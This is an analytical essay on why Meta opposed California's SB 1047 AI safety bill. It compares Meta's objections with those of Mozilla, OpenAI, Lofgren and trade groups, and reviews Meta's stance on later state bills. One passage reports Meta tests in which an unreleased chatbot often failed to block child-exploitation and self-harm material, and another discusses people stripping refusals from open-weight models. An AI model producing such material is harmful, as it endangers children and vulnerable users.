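Wiener did not add that limit to the clauses that decided whether a developer could release a model. Those clauses applied even to altered copies that the developer would never see. Before release, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm, and plan tests that accounted for later modifications. It also had to withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable such a harm.

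The bill's list of modifications included removing a model's safeguards. The owner of a closed model can count monitoring and user bans among its safeguards, but a company that publishes weights has to assume that somebody will remove even the model's refusals. Such a company could comply only if the model would not be unreasonably dangerous without them, or if it found safeguards that survive retraining.

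Sherman was therefore right that the bill would burden open developers more than closed ones, and Wiener was also right to reply that it "doesn't ban open sourcing". It would have stopped a company from publishing a covered model that remained unreasonably dangerous after someone had tampered with it, and allowed other open releases. Whether that restriction is a flaw in the bill or its purpose depends on how likely one thinks such a model is.

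#### When responsibility passes to someone else

SB 1047 released a developer from responsibility for an altered copy of its model, but only after someone else had done a great deal of further training. On 5 June the threshold was 25% of the compute used to train the original model. On 20 June it became a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations.

The fixed threshold was slightly worse for the original developer of a model only just large enough to be covered, because the earlier threshold, 25% of 10^26 operations, was 2.5 × 10^25, slightly below the fixed one. It was much better for the developer of a model ten times larger, because the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to the same fixed number.

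Both thresholds were far above what people need to change how a model behaves. If the largest version of Llama 3.1 had been a covered model, someone would have had to train it on about 12 trillion more tokens, most of the training needed to build it from scratch, before taking over responsibility from Meta. Meta would have remained responsible if a hobbyist had spent an afternoon removing the model's refusals.

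The committee's staff saw the problem and compared a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The smaller figure is one part in 65 million of the larger. The original developer would have to guarantee safety across this range, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Their remedy was to let state regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

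This is the best evidence that Meta had a real grievance, because it comes from staff who supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous". The August amendments made a fine-tuner responsible only if it also spent more than $10 million. This protected start-ups that adapt other companies' models, but it left the original developer responsible for slightly more of what those start-ups made.

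#### What Meta would have been responsible for

Meta overstated the bill's consequences. According to The Markup, Meta argued that developers would hold back open releases for fear of being held responsible for all the ways others might use their code. SB 1047 concerned only catastrophes, which it called "critical harms," and a scam or fake photograph made with Llama would have fallen far short of that threshold.

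The bill also excluded harms from information that people could find elsewhere. This exclusion is close to the search-engine test that Zuckerberg proposed a month after Sherman's letter. In July Wiener added another exclusion for cases where someone combines a model with other software and the model does not materially contribute to the harm. Meta and Wiener were closer on what should count as harm than either side's rhetoric suggested.

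Sherman's remaining complaint about openness was that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups" to compete. Wiener replied the same day, "It doesn't cover startups." That doesn't answer the complaint if Sherman meant businesses that build on Llama, as he probably did. They could be exempt from every duty in the bill and still suffer if Meta stopped publishing its weights.

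How much they would have suffered depends on what Meta withheld. They would have kept Llama 3.1 and, by the arithmetic above, probably Muse Spark Open too. They stood to lose some future open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with whatever else Meta held back out of excessive caution. That second loss could be real, since companies do avoid legal activities that look risky, but outsiders can't check it because only Meta knows what it would have done.

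### Objections that any developer could make

Meta's complaint about missing standards applied to closed models as well as open ones. In a passage the Washington Examiner quoted, Sherman wrote that nobody had yet set benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. In June 2024 researchers had some tests for dangerous biological knowledge and hacking ability, but nobody had agreed on what score made a model too dangerous to release.

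The text of 5 June made this worse by requiring developers to "implement all covered guidance". That included industry best practices and guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, and from the Frontier Model Division, a state office that did not yet exist. A company could reasonably object to a legal duty to follow documents that nobody had written. If Sherman was reading that text, his phrase about a mandate described it fairly.

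From 20 June, the bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal by the bill's supporters to a similar complaint from members of Congress, pointed out that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance on testing, and that NIST published some in July anyway. By July, the complaint was mostly out of date.

The amendment, however, required each developer to choose its own tests, state what results would be good enough, and describe the tests so that outsiders could repeat them. The developer would learn whether it had chosen well only if the attorney general challenged it. Some companies would prefer that freedom to a checklist written by the state, but Sherman's complaint suggests that Meta would rather have known exactly what it had to do.

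Meta had nevertheless already promised to do much of this. Senator Scott Wiener's office later listed it among the developers that had voluntarily committed to test their models and adopt safety protocols. In May 2024, a month before the letter, Meta and other companies also pledged at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Meta could consistently make these promises and object to courts enforcing them, but it could not have thought that testing was pointless without agreed benchmarks.

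The duty to give assurances before release changed more than once. Under the bill as it stood on 5 June, a developer could avoid most duties if it determined before training that the model would not have hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, so every covered model needed a safety protocol and a risk assessment.

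That protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean certainty. The final text instead required "reasonable care", the standard in negligence cases, where courts ask whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken. A developer that met this standard could defend itself even if a catastrophe followed.

#### Penalties and lawsuits

The fines would have been small relative to Meta's revenue, which averaged about $23 million an hour in 2025. A court could impose up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. If the bill had covered Llama 3.1, at a cost of $170 million, the maximum fines would have been $17 million for a first violation and $51 million for a later one.

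Damages were more serious because they had no such cap. Under the July text, the state could recover damages, including punitive damages, and a court could order a developer to delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The order would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it could end a closed model as a product, but copies of an open model would remain elsewhere.

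Wiener wrote in his letter of 1 July that developers already faced broader liability under ordinary law, because anyone a model injures can sue its maker. According to CalMatters, the Assembly's Judiciary Committee took a similar view of existing law. But the bill would still have made a lawsuit easier to win, because each developer would have had to write down its tests and safeguards. A cautious lawyer might well fear that document more than the fine, since after a disaster the state could use it to compare what the company did with what it had promised.

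Wiener also told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". But the 1 July text let the state seek fines for any violation, although it reserved shutdown and deletion orders for cases of harm or imminent threat. Later that month Anthropic wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposing a move away from enforcement before harm, which would have been pointless if Wiener's description were correct. The August amendments brought the text much closer to what he had said in July.

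The July text would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill onto a developer's users. Llama's licence makes users cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over what they did with the model, but Meta could not have used it to pass on liability under the bill. This mattered particularly to Meta because it charged most users nothing, so it had no fees from them to cover the risk. The clause would have cost Meta money only if Meta had first broken one of its own duties under the bill.

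#### Audits and whistleblowers

The bill's audit requirements became stricter as it was amended. The 5 June version made outside audits optional, the next required them from 2028, and the final version required them every year from 2026. It also dropped the Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited the auditors, so developers would have had less help from the state in deciding who was qualified.

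An audit costs about the same whether or not a company publishes its model's weights. A leading complaint about audits would therefore have been some evidence that Meta cared more about cost than openness, but press accounts of Sherman's letter do not report such a complaint.

The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google also said little in their letters about the bill's protection for whistleblowers, employees who report dangers to the authorities. Meta would not make its California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, available to discuss the subject. A company afraid of lawsuits has good reason to dislike whistleblowers but also good reason not to say so in a letter to a legislator, so Meta's silence is very weak evidence of its views.

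### Waiting for national standards

In his objection about benchmarks, Sherman wrote that industry and governments were already working out which tests and frameworks to use. His argument suggests that California should wait for them. The trade associations that opposed SB 1047 argued more directly for national consistency.

It is sensible to argue that fifty different sets of testing rules would cost a lot and add little safety, since a model released in California is available in Texas the same day. But Wiener had taken care to avoid a conflict with federal policy on which models to cover. He used the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and added a cost condition that made his rule narrower.

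Waiting also made sense only if the federal government was going to act. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence it would, and warned that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That removed part of the legal basis for the national effort Sherman had pointed to seven months earlier.

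This argument does not depend on whether a company publishes its weights. A believer in openness could make it, since a bad state rule on open models is easier to prevent if states do not legislate on the subject. But OpenAI or Google could make the same argument. It is evidence of Meta's motive only if Meta also opposes state rules that would not affect open models.

### Meta's response to the amendments

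If Meta objected to SB 1047 only out of concern for openness, amendments that protected open models should have softened its opposition. Wiener made several such amendments in June. They set a clear limit on the bill's shutdown requirement, gave the open-source community a seat on the board overseeing the new state office, and instructed regulators to consult that community.

Meta maintained its objections. In early August, McKinley told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" but remained worried about innovation, particularly open source. He also called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). To red-line a bill is to mark it up with proposed changes.

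About a week later Wiener amended the bill again. He removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, relaxed the legal standard for safety measures, and narrowed the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Meta declined to discuss the changes. After the bill passed, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched, asked Newsom to veto it. He did, and Meta welcomed the decision, saying the bill would have stifled innovation, cost jobs and broken with California's tradition of open-source development.

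Wiener's June amendments removed duties that an open developer could not physically perform, but left the harder problem of its responsibility for dangerous altered copies. A sincere believer in openness would still have objected to that responsibility in August, so Meta's continued opposition does not show that its argument was insincere.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also objected, though Stanford did not share Meta's commercial interest in selling advertisements or lowering the price of rivals' models. He told the Los Angeles Times that the latest changes to the bill were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academic institutions and open-source communities.

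The August changes, by contrast, mostly reduced legal risk. They made fines harder to impose, removed the perjury provision, and adopted a standard of care that company lawyers know well. These changes gave a company worried only about liability more reason to accept the bill, but Meta still opposed it. Liability may still have mattered to Meta, because having no bill would be less risky than having a milder one.

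So Meta's refusal to change its position was about equally likely whichever motive was strongest. It also fits Zuckerberg and LeCun's long-held view that people exaggerate the dangers of advanced AI.

McKinley's remark about red-lining is more informative. A bill that regulates audits, testing, computing clusters and whistleblowers may well be hard to repair if a company dislikes most of it. But if the problem was open weights, one sentence could have fixed it by exempting models whose weights anyone can download. A narrower change could have ended a developer's responsibility once somebody else had removed its safeguards.

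Wiener would probably have refused both, since stripped-down copies of open models were among the things his supporters feared most. His refusal would still have helped Meta by showing Newsom and the public that openness really was the obstacle to agreement. McKinley instead told the newspaper that the bill as a whole was the problem. This is only modest evidence that Meta wanted more than protection for open release, because it was a lobbyist's offhand comment to an editorial board.

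Meta's 2026 safety rules forbid it to release a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the danger, even if an attacker retrains the weights. This requirement is very close to the duty in SB 1047 that open-source developers found hardest to accept, and Meta followed its own requirement when it published Muse Spark Open.

The models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1, so Meta may have come to take the danger more seriously. But it can no longer easily say that such a duty makes open release impossible. SB 1047 would have added an outside auditor to check Meta's judgement and given the attorney general the power to take the company to court.

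## How Meta's objections compare with those of other opponents

Some of the many other opponents of SB 1047 could not have shared all of Meta's possible motives. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software and owns no social network. OpenAI sold access to closed models and had no open-weight strategy in 2024. If Meta's objections matched Mozilla's and differed from OpenAI's, that would be some evidence that Meta cared about openness.

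### Groups that wanted open models

On 8 August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener together. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes its own models. The three organisations supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, its plan for a public computing cluster. They then asked for changes in four areas:

- a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", the standard the bill then set for safety measures;
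- lighter duties on developers, especially the duty to specify tests showing that altered copies were safe;
- a requirement that the state regularly update which models the bill covered, and relax the criteria as models proved harmless;
- a broader definition of open source that would include models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

They compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison understates the fear of the bill's supporters, who worried that a model could give criminals skills they lacked, which a word processor does not do. Their last request would have helped Meta, since Llama's licence has such restrictions. But they were hardly writing on Meta's behalf, because they also suggested that Wiener consult the Open Source Initiative, which had been telling Meta for a year that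 Llama was not open source.

They did not complain about fines, audits or whistleblowers, and they did not ask California to leave the subject to the federal government. Meta's objections are similar to theirs in content. Its main ones, about open-source providers, missing benchmarks and start-ups, all have some counterpart in their letter.

Wiener's amendments a week later removed the "reasonable assurance" standard, but Mozilla (2024) still criticized the bill after it passed. Mozilla thanked Wiener for his changes but asked Newsom to pursue alternatives. The one specific problem it cited was that a state board could set the computing thresholds without having to update them as AI proved safe, which Mozilla thought would harm start-ups and universities. That worry was probably exaggerated. As Understanding AI had pointed out in July, regulators could not change the $100 million cost condition,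 and few universities spend that much on training a model.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group with no AI product to sell, went further. In March EFF (2024) described its position as "support if amended", but its amendment would have cut the bill down to CalCompute, removing all the safety duties. Some of its reasons had nothing to do with open weights. It disliked making data-centre operators collect customers' personal information and keep records for seven years, and it worried that officials could order the shutdown of models people were using lawfully.

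### Companies and trade groups with other interests

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on 21 August, after the last major amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because chemical and biological weapons are a matter of national security and the experts on them work for federal agencies. He wrote that there would be too few of these experts if states competed to hire them. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He mentioned open models once, saying that federal authorities should decide the balance between open and closed ones.

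Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although Kwon did object to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill. He could have made the same objection to any state AI safety bill.

Google complained that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Meta made much the same complaint when it claimed the bill would deter innovation in the state. Google's leading models were closed, so this objection didn't depend on having an open-weight strategy.

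The closed companies' opposition to SB 1047 is a little surprising. The AI Alliance, which Meta launched with IBM, argued that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. If so, OpenAI and Google stood to gain customers from it. Zuckerberg had suggested in July that some closed providers lobby governments against open source, but a month later two of the largest opposed the bill, as Meta did. They presumably thought its other burdens, or the precedent it would set, outweighed any advantage over Meta. Meta would have faced those burdens too, so it had enough reason to oppose the bill even if it had never published a model.

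The argument about openness also spread beyond people who publish models. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged Assembly members to vote no, warning that liability would prevent companies from open-sourcing large models. They compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee every vehicle that anyone might build around the engine, and holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm. The claim about automatic liability was wrong, because by then the bill asked only for reasonable care. They also warned that automated phishing would count as a critical harm, though it would have counted only if it caused a catastrophe.

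A business lobby uses whatever arguments work. Its use of the open-source argument doesn't make Meta insincere, but it means a company could make that argument without caring much about open source.

### Lofgren's letter

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made most of Meta's arguments in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that tests for dangerous models were underdeveloped, that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse, and that small companies depend on models that large ones give away. She also cited a federal report from July that advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. Unlike Meta, she supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

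Lofgren's objection that companies would have to follow guidance that did not yet exist was out of date, because since June they had only had to consider it. She also thought developers would have to build kill switches into their models, but Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, repeated that the shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's possession.

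Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI, had disputed Wiener's reading a few days earlier. Its lawyers noticed that the bill limited the duty for derivatives but not for the covered model itself. Wiener's reading is still better, because the summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that even an unaltered downloaded copy counted as a derivative.

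As evidence that companies might avoid California, Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision to withhold its multimodal models from Europe. Wiener replied that his bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it developed its models. If he was right, Meta could not have avoided the bill by withholding a model from Californians, as it had from Europeans. It would have had to comply or not release the model anywhere. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill's text contained no condition about doing business in California and that developers could avoid the bill by moving. The two sides predicted different reactions partly because they disagreed about whom the bill covered.

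The table sets Meta's objections beside those of four other opponents.

| Point | Meta | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Lofgren | OpenAI | CalChamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight burdens | "Unrealistic obligations" on providers | Main concern | Developers would stop releasing models | Federal authorities should strike the balance | Large models could not be open-sourced |
| Liability | Developers would fear blame for others' uses | Share responsibility according to who can prevent harm | Opposes liability for downstream misuse | Not raised | Central objection |
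| Vague standards | No benchmarks exist | Define "reasonable assurance" | Science of testing is immature | Not raised | "Reasonable care" is unclear |
| Federal authority | Governments and industry are already developing tests | Not raised | Cites federal advice on open weights | Main concern | Wants a national approach |
| Start-ups | Would lose a way to compete | Depend on open models | Depend on larger firms' models | Might leave California | Would lose access to the latest models |
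| Change that would win support | None named publicly | Changes in four areas | None; set the bill aside | None; regulate federally | None; the bill cannot be fixed |

Everyone in the table raised concerns about start-ups, so that objection cannot help to identify Meta's motive. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon cover start-ups directly, and counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to further training of a model the bill already covered, and none of the three was made that way. Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents start-ups, argued more plausibly that start-ups benefit when large developers compete and publish their models.

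The opponents differed more clearly in how much they emphasized federal authority. The groups most committed to openness didn't mention it, while OpenAI's objections were almost entirely about it. Meta was somewhere in between, pointing to work that governments and industry were already doing but not making national security the main issue.

### How independent the opponents were

Other opponents used Meta's decision about its own product as evidence that the bill was dangerous. Their letters are less separate than they look, because the writers read and quoted one another. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta's withdrawal from Europe, using the same news article that Lofgren cited five days later. OpenAI then quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might not release models in California, which she had supported with the example of Meta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited her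 letter.

Some of the opponents had closer connections to Meta. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, sat on Meta's board. Hugging Face was a founding member of the AI Alliance, so it belonged to Meta's coalition as well as to the group used here to represent belief in openness. The Alliance argued in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). When it later requested a veto, it again focused on open-source development and start-ups. A coalition formed to promote open AI would be expected to take this position, but its support for Meta is not independent, because Meta helped to create it.

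Some other opponents had financial ties to the industry. Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose leaders criticised the bill, receives funding from companies including Google and IBM, as Bloomberg Law noted. One of those leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned that limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, an argument that CalChamber (2024) promoted. She had a good reason of her own for this warning, since students cannot properly study a model without its weights. These ties don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies often fund and promote people who already agree with them.

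Wiener's position gave all his critics a reason to talk about openness. He had said publicly that he supported open source, and by early June he was promising amendments to protect it. A lobbyist worried about lawsuits would have had good reason to present that worry as a threat to open models, because Wiener was already making concessions on them. Since there are so few letters to compare and the critics had such a strong reason to sound alike, the similarity between Meta's complaints and Mozilla's is only weak evidence of a shared motive.

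### What would have won their support

Opponents of a bill can more easily borrow each other's wording than say which changes would be enough, because legislators might then make those changes. Anthropic, which sold closed models, took that risk on 23 July, when it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It asked them to move away from enforcement before harm and to drop the Frontier Model Division.

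Wiener agreed to many of Anthropic's proposals. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. It believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic, a large developer, had obtained enough of the changes it wanted to stop objecting.

Meta also said it shared Wiener's goals, but press accounts of Sherman's letter do not mention any proposed amendments. About two weeks after Anthropic proposed its changes, and around the time Mozilla and its partners sent their own list, McKinley told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was hard to red-line. Meta may have suggested wording in private, but it did not publicly propose changes as Anthropic and the Mozilla group did.

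The difference between Meta's objections and those of other opponents is smaller than it first appears. Mozilla and its partners also said the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure", which is close to what McKinley said. Mozilla still opposed the bill after Wiener had addressed some of its concerns. Anthropic took catastrophic risks more seriously than Meta's leaders did, so it had more reason to want some kind of bill.

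Refusing to bargain also doesn't show that an opponent feared lawsuits in particular. Lofgren had no models to be sued over, and she asked the legislature to set the bill aside. She and her colleagues stayed opposed after the August amendments. In a second letter, they acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems in the bill's "underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

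Still, Meta had more to gain than Lofgren did from fixing the clauses on open weights, and Anthropic's success shows that Wiener was willing to bargain with a large developer. Meta's failure to name its terms publicly therefore slightly strengthens the impression from McKinley's remark that the company objected to the bill as a whole.

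## How Meta treated other state bills

SB 1047 would have burdened open weights and made developers easier to sue, so either concern could explain Meta's opposition. Other bills make it easier to tell the two apart. Legislators have since written safety laws that hardly affect downloaded models, and rules for chatbots that talk to children. Meta has backed some bills that put duties on Apple and Google.

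| Bill | Main duty | Burden on open weights | Meta's own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Prevent catastrophic harm, including by altered copies | Heavy | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Slight | Cautious praise |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | Have a safety plan, and withhold models that tests show to be unreasonably dangerous | Possibly heavy | Unclear, though it lobbied |
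| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | Close to SB 53 | Slight | Unclear |
| AB 1064 (California, 2025) | Keep children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them | Slight | Declined to say, though it lobbied |
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Tell users a companion chatbot is AI, and have a plan for talk of suicide | Slight | Unclear |
| AB 1018 (California, 2025–26) | Regulate automated systems used for important decisions about people | Almost none | Unclear |
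| AB 1043 (California, 2025) | Make operating systems and app stores pass users' age ranges to apps | None | Supported |

Trade associations took positions on most of these bills, but their positions are not always a good guide to Meta's.

### SB 53

Wiener's second AI safety bill requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Edwards (2025), in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, noted that it does not require safety tests. Wiener also dropped the shutdown requirement and the clauses on altered copies, so the bill makes publishing weights only slightly more burdensome.

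Meta's tone changed accordingly. In September 2025, with SB 53 on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balances guardrails with innovation and that "SB 53 is a step in that direction", though he saw room for improvement (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). Tech Policy Press reported that after Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" but did not openly endorse it. Anthropic had endorsed it outright.

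Meta did not attack SB 53, although it concerns the same dangers as SB 1047. This suggests that Meta had reasons for opposing SB 1047 other than Zuckerberg and LeCun's belief that the dangers are exaggerated.

Meta's treatment of SB 53 is weaker evidence about its other motives, because Senator Scott Wiener removed the burden on open weights and most of the legal exposure at the same time. He told Zeff that SB 1047 was "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill". Compliance was also cheap. Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law commitments that Meta and other developers had already made voluntarily. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Meta earns in under three minutes.

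When Meta praised SB 53, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought Newsom would probably sign it, and a company gains little by attacking a bill that is about to become law. On the day TechCrunch published Cullinan's comment, Axios' *Exclusive: Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported that Meta was funding a new political committee against what it considered poorly crafted state technology bills. Meta counted 1,100 state technology proposals that year. It evidently did not consider SB 53 one of the worst, but it had not accepted state regulation in general.

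### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found that it posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. This rule was close to the hardest part of SB 1047. How much it would have burdened open weights depends on whether the tests had to account for outsiders retraining the model.

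On 17 June, two trade associations that include Meta asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York Senate Bill S6953B. Writing for NetChoice, Hedger (2025) argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and hold the wrong people liable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), objected that developers would be held responsible for uses they could not control and that open AI research would suffer. The AI Alliance, Meta's coalition with IBM, then bought advertisements against the bill. Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the advertisements cost $17,000 to $25,000 over about a month and could have reached more than two million people.

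Meta's role is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like RAISE. This shows that Meta cared about the bill, but not whether it wanted a veto or particular amendments, or which clause it objected to.

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has voted, and in December Hochul proposed replacing the original text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported that one person involved saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill, since the largest developers already had the same duties in California. The main addition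 was that New York's attorney general could also punish violations.

The version she signed later that month moved slightly back toward the original bill. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It no longer included the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, welcomed a law "largely" aligned with California's.

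The final law is poor evidence of what the industry, or any one company, wanted removed. Transformer's sources said that Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC was seeking, and that the group preferred some of the original wording to California's. The law also resembles SB 53 too closely to be a separate test of Meta's motives, because Hochul cut the burden on open weights and the legal risk at the same time.

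### Chatbots for children

Rules on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, mentors or romantic partners, look like a better test because they apply to the service and not to the weights.

California's legislature passed two such bills in September 2025. AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges with a child. SB 243 was milder. Its main requirements were that companies tell users they are talking to AI, have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from directing minors to engage in sexual conduct (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*).

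AB 1064 set a very demanding standard, because a language model can produce almost anything if a user tries for long enough. Meta's own tests show how hard that standard would be to meet. Benzinga reported that a witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company cited tests in which an unreleased Meta chatbot often failed to block material involving child exploitation and self-harm. Meta replied that it had cancelled the product because of those tests. That was a sensible response, but under AB 1064 similar results for a chatbot already on sale would have been damaging evidence.

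Meta and Google both reported lobbying on AB 1064 in a year when their spending jumped in the second half, according to Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, blamed social media companies for a last-minute rush of new lobbyists against her. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not which side it took. Meta spokeswoman Rachel Holland did not comment on specific bills when asked whether the company opposed any of those then before Newsom, according to ArcaMax.

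The trade associations were more open about their positions, but they disagreed about SB 243. CCIA (2025) opposed AB 1064 in a joint letter, and TechNet, another association to which Meta belongs, also opposed it. CCIA warned of a wave of lawsuits over subjective standards, such as a restriction on chatbots that prioritize validating a user's beliefs over accuracy. CCIA came to support SB 243 as the more reasonable alternative, while TechNet continued to oppose both bills. Meta's view of SB 243 can't be inferred from these positions because it was a dues-paying member of both associations.

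Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he said might amount to a total ban on minors' use of AI companions. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that TechNet thanked him. TechNet's members also include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta probably opposed AB 1064. It lobbied on the bill but said nothing publicly about it, which is hard to explain if it was in favour. A company accused of harming children has good reason to publicise its support for a child-safety bill, as Meta did for AB 1043 in the same month.

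Even so, opposing AB 1064 would not necessarily show that Meta was protecting its business. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a personal AI agent, and someone who sincerely held that view could object to a law that might shut out everyone under 18. Newsom had the same objection, and he had no chatbot business to protect. Opposition to SB 243 would be stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because it is difficult to think of a principled reason why a chatbot should not disclose that it is a chatbot. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, legislators took up a bill in 2026 to expand the protections in SB 243 by changing when operators have to apply them, so Meta may still have to take a public position.

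### Automated decisions

AB 1018 has even less to do with the argument about openness. It regulates systems that make or help make "consequential decisions" about people, and puts duties on those who build or use them. According to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems*, amendments of 5 September 2025 removed generative AI from the bill. Almost nothing left in it would affect a downloadable language model.

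Business groups opposed the bill anyway. TechNet (2025) and its allies complained that it covered too many industries and low-risk systems, and asked for it to exempt businesses with up to 100 employees. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2025) records that the bill had passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 and was ready for a final vote in the Senate on 30 August 2026.

The coalition's letter shows how much opposition a technology bill can attract even when it doesn't affect open weights. But the letter should not count as Meta's opposition, because TechNet represents many companies, and employers and software vendors had more obvious reasons than Meta to worry about this bill.

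### Age checks by Apple and Google

Meta publicly supported AB 1043. From 2027, the law will let parents setting up a child's device have it send a signal with the child's age range. The ranges are under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adult, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026). Operating systems and app stores must pass the signal on to apps. In practice, this duty falls largely on Apple and Google, which face penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation.

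In *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025), Dan Sachs, Meta's vice president of state policy, praised the bill for centralising age verification within app stores and operating systems, "which Meta supports".

A decent argument for this approach is that a parent enters a child's age once, so dozens of apps don't each have to collect identity documents. The trade body for age-verification companies, whose members sell the alternative, told Privacy Daily (2025) that the bill verified nothing and covered only apps. The group wanted checks as close as possible to the harm, which for social media would mean on Meta's own services.

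Privacy Daily noted that laws and bills in several other states require social media companies to verify ages themselves. Meta was therefore choosing between an age-verification duty on Apple and one on itself, and a company could prefer the first without having any view about AI.

AB 1043 is not purely a case of burdening rivals, however. Google also supported it, and the bill's age signal could make it easier to hold Meta responsible for how it treats children, because Meta could no longer claim not to know a user's age.

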